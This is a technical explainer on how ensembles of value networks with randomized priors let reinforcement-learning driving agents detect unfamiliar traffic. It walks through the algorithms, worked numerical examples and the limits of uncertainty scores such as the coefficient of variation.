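# Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for autonomous driving: using ensemble disagreement to detect unfamiliar traffic

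## Driving decisions, learned values and unfamiliar traffic

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers use it to train software that decides how a car or truck behaves in traffic, mostly in simulation. This software always returns an action, even in situations unlike anything in its training. Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning also estimates how well the training data support each action. One way to do this is to train several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. Large differences suggest that the agent lacks relevant training, and the vehicle can then take a cautious predefined action instead.

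A driving agent needs to estimate its uncertainty because it may meet situations that were missing from its training. *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2020) describes agents trained to drive a truck with a trailer on a simulated one-way highway, among cars with desired speeds between 15 and 35 m/s (54 to 126 km/h). The training traffic included no stationary vehicles. In one test, the truck started in the right-hand lane at 25 m/s, with a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead and slower traffic blocking the next lane. A standard agent, which does not estimate its uncertainty, still chose an action at every step, gave no warning, and braked too late to avoid a collision.

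The truck had room to stop. Its sensors reached 200 metres, and the hardest braking available to the agent, 4 m/s², brings a vehicle from 25 m/s to rest in about 78 metres. Moving traffic seldom requires braking that hard. To match the speed of a car ahead doing 15 m/s, the truck has to lose only 10 m/s, and if it brakes gently at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks by 50 metres. Stopping for a stationary vehicle with the same gentle braking takes more than 310 metres. A sound response to ordinary traffic can therefore be fatal in traffic that looks only slightly different, although this arithmetic does not prove what the network had learned.

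When to brake for an obstacle is a tactical decision. *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, 2021) follows a common division of the driving task into three levels. Strategic decisions concern the route. Tactical decisions, such as when to change lane or whether to stop at an intersection, adapt the route plan to the current traffic. The operational level turns the chosen manoeuvre into a detailed trajectory and controls the vehicle's actuators.

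Engineers can also write tactical rules by hand. The Carnegie Mellon team that won the DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless cars, used separate software modules for separate driving scenarios. Hoel doubts that this approach can scale from a controlled event to the variety of real roads, because nobody can anticipate every situation and code a suitable response. The argument is plausible, but it also counts against the learned agent, because engineers cannot anticipate every situation to train it on either.

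### States, actions and values

The *state*, s, is the description of the traffic that the agent receives at a given moment. In the highway study, it consisted of the positions and speeds of the ego vehicle (the one the agent controls) and the other vehicles within sensor range. The *action*, a, is what the agent does next. Hoel and colleagues allowed ten actions: three mild accelerations (−1, 0 or 1 m/s²), each combined with staying in lane, moving left or moving right, and one hard braking action. A *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state.

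The *reward*, r, is a number that the simulator returns after each action, and it was the only thing in the training that separated good driving from bad. On the highway the agent earned a positive reward that rose with its speed. It lost 10 points for a collision or for leaving the road, 10 for following too closely or forcing another driver into an emergency stop, and 1 for starting a lane change.

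Since an action can have consequences many seconds later, the agent does not maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones discounted:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here t is the current time step and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step into the future. The highway study used γ = 0.99 and one-second steps, so a 10-point penalty counts as about 9 points if it is ten seconds away and 3.7 points if it is a hundred seconds away.

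The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the expected return of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. An agent with correct Q-values for every state could take the action with the highest Q-value without any further planning. But traffic has too many states to list their values in a table, so a neural network, called the value network, estimates them.

The standard method is the Deep Q-Network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for video games. The network takes in a state and puts out one Q-value for each available action. During training the agent stores its experiences, each consisting of a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state s′. The algorithm draws random batches from this store and computes a target for each experience:

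$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

In words, the value of an action should equal the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state. Training adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between this target and the current estimate Q(s, a). If staying in lane brings a reward of 0.9 and the highest Q-value in the next state is 80, the target is 0.9 + 0.99 × 80 = 80.1, so training raises an estimate of 70 for staying in lane. If the action ends in a collision, there is no next state and the target is the reward alone, about −10. Over many updates, the low value spreads back from the collision to earlier states from which a crash was likely.

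The target contains an estimate from the network itself. In the driving studies, that estimate comes from an older copy of the network, which stays fixed for many training steps to stabilise learning.

### What a single network leaves out

A DQN agent estimates a value for each action in a fixed list and picks the action with the highest value. There is always a highest value, so the agent on the highway could choose an action when it encountered the stopped vehicle. Hoel and colleagues describe DQN's output as a maximum likelihood estimate, roughly the value that best fits the training data, and point out that it doesn't include any measure of its uncertainty.

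The training data constrain the network's Q-values only in and around the states they contain. The network still computes a Q-value for any other input in the right format, but the result depends on how weights fitted to the training states happen to extrapolate. A Q-value of 75 looks the same whether it is based on thousands of similar experiences or none. A wide gap between the Q-values of the best and second-best actions is not evidence of a reliable choice either, since the data may support neither value.

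### Impossible, rare and random events

The *training distribution* is the range and frequency of situations that the agent met in training. A situation outside it is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD. Whether a situation is OOD depends on the particular agent's training. Drivers meet stationary traffic on highways every day, but it was OOD for an agent whose simulator contained only moving cars. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so almost every state differs at least slightly from all earlier ones, and a useful agent has to generalise across such differences. A new situation is therefore OOD only if the training data contain too little that is similar to it, which is a matter of degree.

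Some situations are impossible under the training conditions. A simulator of a one-way road never generates an oncoming car, however long training lasts, so someone has to notice the omission and change the simulator. Other situations are possible but rare, such as an unlucky combination of positions and speeds at an intersection. More training will eventually supply examples, though perhaps too few for a reliable estimate. Hoel hypothesizes that such rarity explains some collisions in familiar traffic. A situation that is impossible in a simulator may also be possible on real roads. For example, a car travelling at 55 m/s was impossible in the highway simulator but is only uncommon on a real motorway.

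Training on a much larger scale has not removed the problem. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, trained a standard reinforcement learning policy for 1.5 billion steps on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the robotaxi company. Vehicles under its control reached their goal without a collision in 99.3% of cases on held-out Waymo scenes, but in only 78.0% on another dataset, Argoverse 2. Unfamiliar scenes may not be the only cause of the drop, because the background vehicles in the Argoverse test replayed recorded movements and did not react to the ego vehicle. With the same kind of replay, however, the policy scored 98.0% on a third dataset, nuPlan. How much performance an agent loses outside its training data evidently depends on the new traffic it meets, and the loss cannot be predicted from its Q-values or action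 choices alone.

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) distinguishes *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from missing knowledge, from *aleatoric uncertainty*, which comes from chance in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty arises, for example, when no car in training approached from behind at 55 m/s, so the agent has no data on how quickly such a car closes the gap during a lane change. Training with speeding drivers would reduce this uncertainty.

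Aleatoric uncertainty arises, for example, at an intersection where a building hides the crossing road. After a million passes, the agent could estimate accurately how often a car emerges but still be unable to tell whether one will emerge this time. A sensor with a view around the corner would help, but more training with the same sensors would not.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) illustrates the same distinction with a coin. After many tosses, half of them heads, an observer can be nearly certain that the probability of heads is one half, but the next toss remains as unpredictable as the first. For a driving agent, high epistemic uncertainty means that its estimates deserve little trust and that its training has a gap. Aleatoric uncertainty can be high even when the estimates are excellent, and it calls for a choice about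 how much risk to accept for a faster crossing.

### From exploration to driving

Researchers began using distributions over Q-values in place of single numbers before deep learning, originally to improve exploration rather than safety. *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998) gave each state-action pair a probability distribution over its Q-value and updated it as rewards came in. An agent in training has to choose between actions with a good record and actions it has hardly tried, and a wide distribution marks an action that might be better than it looks. The method stored a separate distribution for every state-action pair, which is impractical when the state consists of continuous positions and speeds.

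*Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) applied the idea to neural networks. Its network split into ten branches, each with its own estimate of the Q-values. At the start of each game, the agent picked one branch at random and followed it to the end, so its strategy stayed consistent. Across 49 Atari games, it reached human performance about 30% faster on average than the DQN agent with conventional random exploration. In 2018, Osband and colleagues added a fixed random network to each ensemble member so that members can differ where data are missing.

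In their 2020 highway study, Hoel and colleagues used this method to reject actions with high uncertainty when the trained agent was driving, whereas during exploration high uncertainty is a reason to try an action. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg applied the approach to intersections the same year, and in 2021 Hoel and colleagues combined it with an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

Companies now use reinforcement learning to develop commercial driving systems, though in forms very different from a DQN with ten actions. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving model that learns partly from reinforcement learning and whose outputs are separately validated for safety while it drives. Waymo (2026) considers simulation in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the vehicle essential for this kind of training. The chip company NVIDIA offers open software that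 uses reinforcement learning in simulation to improve models first trained on recorded driving. Lambert (2026) reports in *Lucid's 25,000 Bolt robotaxis will run on Nvidia's self-driving software* that the ride-hailing company Bolt plans to run at least 25,000 robotaxis on NVIDIA's driving software, but data collection will not begin until 2027. In *DriveZero*, Wang (2026) trained a policy by reinforcement learning in interactive worlds built from real driving logs, then used it to teach a planner that works from camera images alone. Marvi and colleagues estimate epistemic uncertainty and use it as a training signal. They reward half of the simulated vehicles for raising the uncertainty of their neighbours, which exposes the other half to harder traffic. The finished policy runs without the estimate, so it gives no warning when the traffic is unfamiliar.

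## Training value networks that disagree where experience is missing

An ensemble can detect unfamiliar traffic only if its members agree about familiar traffic and differ elsewhere. Networks that learn the same task from similar experiences end up with similar Q-values, but if they also have the same design, they may extrapolate in similar ways. To make the members differ, Hoel and colleagues use a method from Osband and colleagues that trains each member on its own random sample of the experience and includes in each a fixed random network, called a randomized prior function (RPF).

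### The algorithm step by step

Each of the K ensemble members consists of a trainable network, a fixed prior network of the same design and a memory for experiences. Hoel and colleagues normally used ten members. The training runs as follows:

1. Give all trainable and all prior networks random starting weights, and leave the memories empty.
2. At the start of each episode (one simulated drive), pick one member at random.
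3. At every step of the episode, take the action to which this member gives the highest Q-value.
4. Store the resulting experience in each member's memory with probability 0.5, deciding separately for every member.
5. Draw a random batch of experiences from each member's memory, and adjust that member's trainable network towards targets that it computes itself.

On the highway, the agent repeated this for five million steps, with batches of 32 experiences. After training, the agent chooses actions using the average of all the members' Q-values instead of picking a single member, and it estimates its uncertainty from how much those values differ.

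The sampling in step 4 is a form of *bootstrapping*, a statistical method that repeats a calculation on many random samples from one data set to see how much the result depends on the particular data used. In the ensemble, each member stores about half of all experiences. If a certain kind of crash happened only once in training, about five of the ten members store it, so the members' value estimates for the action that caused it can differ. If it happened a thousand times, every member has about five hundred examples and learns a similar value.

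Steps 2 and 3 determine how the agent explores. The DQN agent in the highway study explored by acting at random, in all of its decisions at first and in 5% of them after a million steps. The ensemble agent instead takes the action to which one randomly picked member gives the highest Q-value. This approximates *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far. If seven members give the highest Q-value to staying in lane and three to moving left, the agent moves left with probability 0.3. The agent explores less as the members come to agree. As in the Atari games, keeping one member for the whole episode makes the actions consistent, which a manoeuvre such as overtaking requires. The method is approximate because it uses only ten members to represent the full range of Q-values that the evidence allows.

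The Q-value of member k is the sum of its two networks:

$$Q_k(s,a) = f_k(s,a) + \beta\, p_k(s,a)$$

Here f_k is the trainable network, p_k is the prior network and β (beta) is a number that sets the weight of the prior. Training changes only f_k, and it minimises the loss

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(f_k^- + \beta p_k\big)(s',a') - \big(f_k + \beta p_k\big)(s,a)\Big)^2\right]$$

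𝔼 is the average over the batch, and f_k⁻ is an older copy of f_k, refreshed every 20,000 steps in the highway study. As in DQN, the loss is the squared difference between target and estimate, but the sum of two networks' outputs replaces the output of a single network.

Hoel and colleagues used Double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation by having the current network choose the next action a′ and the older copy supply its value. They also discarded the last experience of every drive that ended without a collision, so the agent learned as if the drive went on forever. These drives ended because time ran out, which the agent could not have learned to predict because the state contains no clock.

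### Where the disagreement comes from

Each member's prior network never changes, so its trainable network must learn the difference between the target and that prior for their sum to be correct. It learns this from the states in the member's memory, so it cancels the prior in and around those states, but nothing trains it to do so elsewhere.

Suppose that an ensemble has three members and β = 50. In a familiar state, the prior networks output −0.04, 0.01 and 0.05 for staying in lane, which become −2, 0.5 and 2.5 when multiplied by β. The correct Q-value is 80, so the trainable networks have learned to output 82, 79.5 and 77.5, which makes each sum 80. In a new state, the priors' outputs change, but the example assumes that the trainable networks' outputs stay the same.

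| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar state: trainable network | 82 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Familiar state: scaled prior | −2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **Familiar state: Q-value** | **80** | **80** | **80** |
| New state: trainable network | 82 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| New state: scaled prior | 5 | −3 | 1 |
| **New state: Q-value** | **87** | **76.5** | **78.5** |

The members agree exactly in the familiar state but differ by up to 10.5 points in the new one. Their average barely changes, from 80 to 80.7, so the average alone would not show that the situation is new.

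The outputs of real trainable networks also change from one state to the next. If they all rise or fall by the same amount, that shift does not change the differences between the members. The disagreement vanishes only if each trainable network shifts by the amount that offsets the change in its own prior, and without data, training does not push it to do so.

The same reasoning applies to events that can occur in training but rarely do. Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections*, found high disagreement shortly before a collision in the kind of traffic the agent had trained on. They reason that such states seldom enter the updates, so the trainable networks have not yet adapted to their priors in those states.

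Training each network on a random sample of the data, known as bootstrapping, cannot replace the priors, as Osband and colleagues show with a small example. They trained networks on eleven points between −1 and 1, with a target of 5 at the rightmost point and 0 at the other ten. Networks that differed only in their starting weights fitted the data and agreed almost everywhere, even far outside the range. With bootstrapping, the networks disagreed to the right of the data, because some samples contained the 5 and others did not. They still all predicted zero to the left, where every sample contained only zeros. Fixed prior networks address this by making the members' predictions differ where there are no data. Bootstrapping has the same limitation for a driving agent whose drives on some kind of road were all uneventful, because no sample of those drives contains a crash.

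Osband and colleagues also tried a simpler way to keep the members diverse, which pulls each network's weights back towards their random starting values. This is equivalent to adding a separate prior network in linear models, but it worked much worse in deep reinforcement learning. They suggest that this is because a separate prior acts directly on the Q-values, whereas a large network's weights are only loosely related to its output. In one test, the agent moved through a grid in which only one policy earned a positive reward. Only the ensemble with prior networks still learned that policy on large grids, up to 60 steps long. This is evidence that priors keep the members diverse enough to explore, but it does not test whether the remaining diversity indicates dangerous traffic.

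### When an unfamiliar state looks familiar

The earlier layers of a neural network turn its input into intermediate numbers, called features, and the last layer combines these into Q-values. If the new state in the example produced the same features as the familiar state in every network, the priors would again contribute −2, 0.5 and 2.5. All three members would return 80, showing no disagreement, even if staying in lane now led straight to a crash worth −10.

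An ensemble can fail to detect an unfamiliar situation because its input lacks the relevant information. The highway agent receives positions and speeds, so ice on the road does not change the state, and no ensemble using this state could detect the ice.

The network can also lose information from its input. The networks of Hoel and colleagues handle a varying number of vehicles by processing each surrounding vehicle separately and then keeping only the largest value of each feature across vehicles. A vehicle that supplies none of these values has no effect on the output. The prior networks have the same design, but each has its own random weights, so a vehicle that has no effect on one network's output may still affect another's.

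Sharing early layers between members removes this protection. The driving studies use separate networks, but many ensembles share layers to save computation, including the one Osband and colleagues trained on the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines the consequences in an ensemble whose five members shared 89% of their parameters, though it predicted a robot's movements rather than Q-values. Members that share so many parameters make correlated errors, and their disagreement cannot reveal uncertainty that the shared layers fail to represent.

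Replacing the shared layers with five separately trained networks improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0 on four test trajectories, and by 1.8 in a separate check on twenty. But the separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters. When both versions had the same capacity, the gain was 1.8, which was too small for that comparison to detect reliably. Shared layers are therefore a plausible cause of the overconfidence, but this experiment does not isolate their effect.

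*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* points out that the spread, even among fully separate networks, reflects at most uncertainty about the parameters. If the chosen kind of model cannot represent the task, all members can make the same error, which the spread would not reveal.

### The proof for linear models

Osband and colleagues prove that the method produces exactly the right amount of disagreement for linear models. A linear model predicts a number as a weighted sum of given features x. In Bayesian statistics, the *prior* is a probability distribution over the weights before seeing any data, and the *posterior* is that distribution updated with the data. The spread of the posterior is the epistemic uncertainty.

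To train one member, draw weights θ̃ from the prior, add random noise to every target to get ỹ_i, and find the correction θ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\tilde y_i - (\tilde\theta + \theta)^{T} x_i\right)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the data and λ is the variance of the prior. The last term penalises large corrections. Osband and colleagues prove that the final weights, θ̃ + θ, are a random draw from the exact posterior, so an ensemble of such members shows how uncertain the prediction is.

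A model with a single weight shows why this works. Let the feature equal 1 in all n observations, let σ² and λ both equal 1, and let the prior have mean 0. The minimisation then gives

$$\tilde\theta + \theta = \frac{\tilde\theta + \tilde y_1 + \dots + \tilde y_n}{n+1}$$

For a given data set, the numerator contains n + 1 independent random terms, each with variance 1. The variance across members is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 1)² = 1/(n + 1), which is the variance of the Bayesian posterior. It equals the prior variance when there is no data and falls to one hundredth of that after 99 observations.

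If we add a second feature that was 0 in every observation, the data contain no information about its weight, so training leaves that weight at its random starting value in every member. The members then agree when the feature is 0 and disagree when it is not, which is the behaviour a driving agent needs.

The proof does not carry over to deep networks. It requires fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its features during training, and it requires the exact minimum, which gradient descent on a deep network may not find. The driving algorithm also differs from the method in the proof. It resamples experiences instead of adding noise to the targets, its loss does not penalize the size of the correction, and its targets are estimates that keep changing during training. Osband and colleagues present their analysis as a set of "sanity checks" on simple cases and explicitly say that it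 does not certify correctness in complex ones.

### How uncertainty travels back from later states

An agent may have plenty of experience with its present situation but little with what follows. Suppose that staying in lane in state A brings no reward and leads to state B, where the ensemble members' highest Q-values are 87, 76.5 and 78.5. With γ = 0.99, their targets for staying in lane in A are 86.1, 75.7 and 77.7. Because each member learns from its own estimate of B's value, they will keep disagreeing about this action even if every member's memory contains thousands of examples of it. This disagreement is correct because the consequences of the action are uncertain.

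If the algorithm gave all three members the average target of 79.9, they would come to agree about A, and the disagreement would appear only when the vehicle reached B. Each step in the highway study takes one second, so sharing the target would delay the warning by one second here, and by more if the unfamiliar state were further ahead.

Osband and colleagues identify a related fault in some methods that train a single network to represent both a value and its uncertainty. If training minimizes the ordinary squared error and treats the target as independent of the network's estimate, the error is smallest when the estimate has no uncertainty. The network then represents A's value as certain, however uncertain B's is.

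Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, show that shared targets can hide uncertainty or even cause it to raise value estimates. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try anything out. To avoid overestimating values, many offline algorithms compute one pessimistic target from the whole ensemble, such as the mean minus the standard deviation, and train every member towards it. The final estimate is also the mean minus the standard deviation, so uncertainty should always lower it.

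Ghasemipour and colleagues derived the form this penalty takes in extremely wide networks after many updates. With separate targets, the updates carry each member's deviations back from later states before the standard deviation is taken, so the penalty cannot fall below zero. With a shared target, the standard deviations are taken first and the updates then combine them, sometimes with negative weights, because raising a network's value for one input can lower it for another. For example, standard deviations of 1 and 3 with weights of 1 and −0.5 give a penalty of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Subtracting a negative penalty raises the value estimate, so the uncertainty makes the estimate optimistic.

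To check that this can happen, they ran 1,000 simulations of small random problems with linear models, leaving out those in which the values might diverge. In 221 runs, at least one state received a bonus. They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to cross mazes from recorded data, with a reward only at the goal. They tried two kinds of shared target, the ensemble's minimum and its mean minus standard deviation, and both failed completely with 4 and with 64 members. Separate targets beat the best earlier results with both ensemble sizes, although the programs for shared and separate targets differed in only two lines of code. On easier tasks, such as running, a shared minimum did as well as separate targets with 4 members, but increasing the ensemble to 64 made it worse on 7 of 12 data sets.

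The driving algorithm avoids this fault because it uses separate targets and applies its caution only after training. But newer ensemble methods still share targets. *RE-SAC* (2026), a paper on controlling bus fleets, compares two shared targets, the minimum and the mean of ten value networks' estimates. Using the mean removes the systematic lowering caused by taking the minimum, but the paper warns that the higher target is not necessarily more accurate, since the mean may already be too optimistic. Neither target preserves the networks' separate estimates of future reward.

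Newer theory describes the disagreement itself. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, derived an exact formula for infinitely wide value networks whose targets contain their own estimates. After training, the Q-value for a state-action pair x is

$$Q_\infty(x) = Q_0(x) - \Theta_{xX}\,\big(\Theta_{XX} - \gamma\,\Theta_{X'X}\big)^{-1}\big(Q_0(X) - r - \gamma\, Q_0(X')\big)$$

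Q₀ is the network's random output before training, X is the set of state-action pairs in the data, and X′ is the set of pairs that follow them. Θ measures how strongly training on one input changes the output for another. The last bracket is the untrained network's error on the data, and the terms before it determine how much correcting that error changes the output at x. If x is unlike everything in the data, Θ_xX is close to zero and training barely changes the random initial output, so ensemble members with different starting weights disagree. In this theory, the initial output acts as a built-in prior. The separate prior network of Osband and colleagues makes the strength of that prior adjustable through β.

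The rewards r add the same fixed amount to every member's value estimate, so they shift the average but not the spread. For a given policy and dataset, the spread therefore depends on which situations the data cover, not on how dangerous they are. Zanger and colleagues point out that theories of this kind generally leave out feature learning. The formula therefore cannot show whether a trained driving network will map an unfamiliar state onto familiar features.

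### Choosing the number of members and the weight of the prior

A small ensemble gives a noisy estimate of its own spread. According to the theory of Zanger and colleagues, the variance measured with K networks has a relative standard error of √(2/(K − 1)). The error is 100% for three networks, 47% for ten and 26% for thirty. Three networks can therefore easily agree by chance, and tripling an ensemble from ten to thirty networks reduces the error by less than half.

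The benefit of adding ensemble members also depends on the task. In the grid tests of Osband and colleagues, the benefit levelled off early. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that going from 4 to 64 members made no noticeable difference for running robots, but raised the score in one of the largest mazes from 46.8 to 72.6.

The weight of the prior, β, must be large enough to make the ensemble members disagree but small enough for the trainable networks to cancel the prior where they have data. In the exploration tests of Osband and colleagues, agents with a small β settled too early on doing nothing, and agents with a large β learned more slowly. In 2021, Hoel and colleagues found that β and the number of members, K, had little effect on driving in familiar traffic but strongly affected how well the agent detected unfamiliar speeds.

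Hoel and colleagues write that β should grow with the size of the rewards, but their own settings are not proportional to it. They used β = 50 on the highway, where the return can approach 100. At intersections they used β = 1 in 2020, with returns of at most 1, and β = 300 in 2021, with returns of at most 10. Relative to the largest possible return, the prior's weight was 0.5, 1 and 30. The networks and inputs also differed, and the typical size of the prior's output may have differed too. Hoel and colleagues chose these values by informal search because a systematic search would have taken too much computing time. Anyone who applies the method to a new driving task has to tune β again.

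### Computing cost and cheaper substitutes

On a desktop computer, five million training steps of the highway task took 36 hours for DQN and 72 hours for the ensemble. The ensemble took only twice as long with ten times as many trainable networks because their updates can run in parallel. In the 2021 study, three million steps took 12 hours for DQN, 72 for the RPF ensemble and 96 for the method that also estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The RPF ensemble thus took six times as long as DQN, although it had the same number of members as the earlier ensemble. The 2021 networks were much larger, which may have limited how much could run in parallel, but Hoel and colleagues do not explain the difference and had not optimised their programs for speed.

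The highway study also cites a report by Osband and colleagues that the extra time can be as little as 20%. That figure comes from the 2016 network, whose ten branches share most of its layers, so it does not apply to ten separate networks.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that training 64 separate networks ran at 11% of the speed of training one, while training one shared network with 64 outputs ran at 88%. They also tested multi-input multi-output (MIMO) networks, which take in several copies of the input at once and return one prediction for each, and networks whose members apply small individual adjustments to common weights. All these substitutes were competitive with separate networks on the running tasks but failed in the mazes with most settings. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a new MIMO design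 to replace the full ensemble in offline learning. The maze results are a reason to test such designs on hard tasks before relying on their disagreement.

Dropout, an older shortcut, switches off random parts of one network so that repeated runs on the same input give different outputs. Osband and colleagues prove that duplicating the entire training set does not change the spread of these outputs. Dropout therefore cannot distinguish a situation that occurred once from one that occurred a thousand times if the rest of the data grew in the same proportion.

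Zanger and colleagues developed a substitute that needs no ensemble of value networks, called universal value-function uncertainties (UVU). It starts with a fixed random network g and invents a reward for every recorded step:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

This reward makes g(s, a) the correct Q-value. A second network, u, learns Q-values from the invented rewards without access to g. It reproduces g where the data cover everything that follows from an action, but its values are arbitrary where data are missing. The squared difference between u and g therefore measures the uncertainty.

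For example, let g be 3 for the current action and 2 for the next one, with γ = 0.99. The invented reward is 3 − 0.99 × 2 = 1.02. If u has learned the correct value of 2 for the next action, its target for the current one is 1.02 + 0.99 × 2 = 3, and the error is zero. If the next action never occurred in the data and u returns 5 for it, the target becomes 1.02 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.97. The missing next action thus causes an error of nearly 3 for the current action, even though the current action is in the data. For infinitely wide networks, Zanger and colleagues prove that half the expected squared error equals the variance of an ensemble of value networks.

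One test of UVU used a simulated grid with four coloured doors. The recorded data came from an agent that generally performed well but systematically failed at certain tasks, such as opening doors in the north wall. The new agent could refuse some tasks before it started, so a good estimate of its uncertainty raised its score. On the largest grid, ensembles of 3, 15 and 35 networks earned average returns of 4.64, 6.09 and 6.53, and UVU earned 6.72. An agent that refused tasks at random earned 3.39. A method that measured only how new the current state and action were, and ignored what would follow, earned 2.25.

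The result is encouraging for driving because refusing a task resembles handing a driving decision to a cautious fallback. But the agent in the grid could refuse only at the start, whereas a vehicle has to judge its uncertainty at every step among other moving vehicles. UVU's outputs also share their hidden layers. The proof allows this for infinitely wide networks, but in networks of ordinary size an unfamiliar state could still look familiar in all the outputs at once.

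## Measuring disagreement and separating it from chance

To act on disagreement, the agent has to turn the members' Q-values for an action into a single number. In their two studies of 2020, Hoel and colleagues used the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the Q-values divided by their mean:

$$c_v(s,a) = \frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_k[Q_k(s,a)]}}{\mathbb{E}_k[Q_k(s,a)]}$$

Var_k and 𝔼_k are the variance and the mean over the ensemble members. In 2021, Hoel and colleagues used the variance alone. With either score, the agent treats an action as too uncertain if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

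In the earlier three-member example, both scores are zero in the familiar state because the members agree exactly. In the new state, the Q-values of 87, 76.5 and 78.5 have a variance of 20.7 and a standard deviation of 4.6. The standard deviation is 5.6% of the mean, so c_v is 0.056.

### How the reward design changes the score

A percentage is easy to interpret as long as the mean stays well above zero. It did on the highway, because the agent earned a positive reward at almost every step. But the mean depends on how the designer defines the rewards, which has nothing to do with the agent's experience.

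If a driving task never ends and γ = 0.99, subtracting a constant from every reward lowers every Q-value by 100 times that constant. Because all Q-values fall by the same amount, the best action and the spread between ensemble members don't change. The table shows the effect on the scores. Its numbers are calculated from the definitions and are not results from the driving studies.

| Change to the rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | c_v | Variance |
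|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| Subtract 0.75 from each | 5 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Subtract 1 from each | −20 | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.64 |
| Multiply each, and β, by 10 | 800 | 8 | 0.01 | 64 |

Subtracting 0.75 makes c_v sixteen times as large, although the agent's knowledge is unchanged. Subtracting 1 makes c_v negative, so a test that accepts actions with c_v below a positive threshold would accept the action however much the members disagreed. Dividing by the absolute value of the mean would correct the sign, but the score would still become very large when the mean is close to zero.

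In the real highway task, unlike in this example, a collision ends the drive. If ordinary driving were worth −20 and a crash about −10, the agent would therefore learn to crash. A designer wouldn't choose such rewards for the highway task, but other driving tasks do have mean values near zero.

In their 2020 intersection study, Hoel and colleagues gave the agent 1 point for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and small penalties for jerky driving. If the ensemble members' estimates of the return have a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.036, then c_v, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is 0.04. Hoel and colleagues report about the same average for a trained agent. If a collision becomes likely and the mean falls to 0.1, the same standard deviation gives a c_v of 0.36. If the mean falls further to −0.5, c_v is −0.07 and the action passes the test again.

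The study found that c_v also rose shortly before a collision in ordinary traffic. A falling mean may also explain part of this rise, and the published curve can't rule that out because it shows only the ratio. In that case, the members agreed that the outcome would be bad. Braking would still be the right response, but the score would be detecting danger the agent already predicted rather than a lack of experience.

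The variance does not have this problem, because subtracting a constant from all Q-values leaves it unchanged. It does depend on the scale of the rewards, and Hoel and colleagues point out that their thresholds depend closely on this scale. If a designer multiplies all rewards and the weight of the prior, β, by 10, the variance grows by a factor of 100 while c_v stays the same. If β is left unchanged, the mean grows with the rewards but the disagreement from the prior networks does not, so c_v shrinks. Both scores therefore need new tuning when the reward function changes.

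Discounting also reduces the variance. In the 2021 study, γ was 0.95 per one-second step, and the agent normally received no reward until it had crossed the intersection. If the members' values have a standard deviation of 2 at the intersection, the standard deviation fourteen seconds earlier is only about 1, assuming nothing else is uncertain. A fixed variance limit is therefore less sensitive to a distant problem than to a near one. The mean shrinks by the same factor, so c_v would not change.

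The 2021 paper does not explain why it replaced c_v with the variance, and it credits the variance test to the highway study, which had used c_v. Hoel also uses the variance in his thesis. One possible reason for the change is the new reward function, which gave 10 points for crossing and −10 for a collision. With these rewards, the mean is close to zero when a success and a crash are about equally likely. Because c_v divides by the mean, it would be unreliable in the situations where a driving agent most needs a usable score.

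### Learning the whole distribution of returns

Disagreement between Q-values does not measure chance, because each Q-value is already an average over possible outcomes. Suppose one action always returns 8, while another returns 10 with 90% probability and −10 with 10% probability. Both have a Q-value of 8, and the members of a well-trained ensemble will agree on that value for both actions.

*Distributional reinforcement learning* distinguishes the two by learning the probability distribution of the return, written Z(s, a), whose mean is the Q-value. Hoel and colleagues use implicit quantile networks (IQN), which Dabney and colleagues published in 2018. The network represents the distribution by its *quantile function*, F_Z⁻¹(τ). For τ between 0 and 1, this function gives the return that the outcome falls below with probability τ. For the risky action above, the function equals −10 for τ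 below 0.1 and 10 for τ above 0.1.

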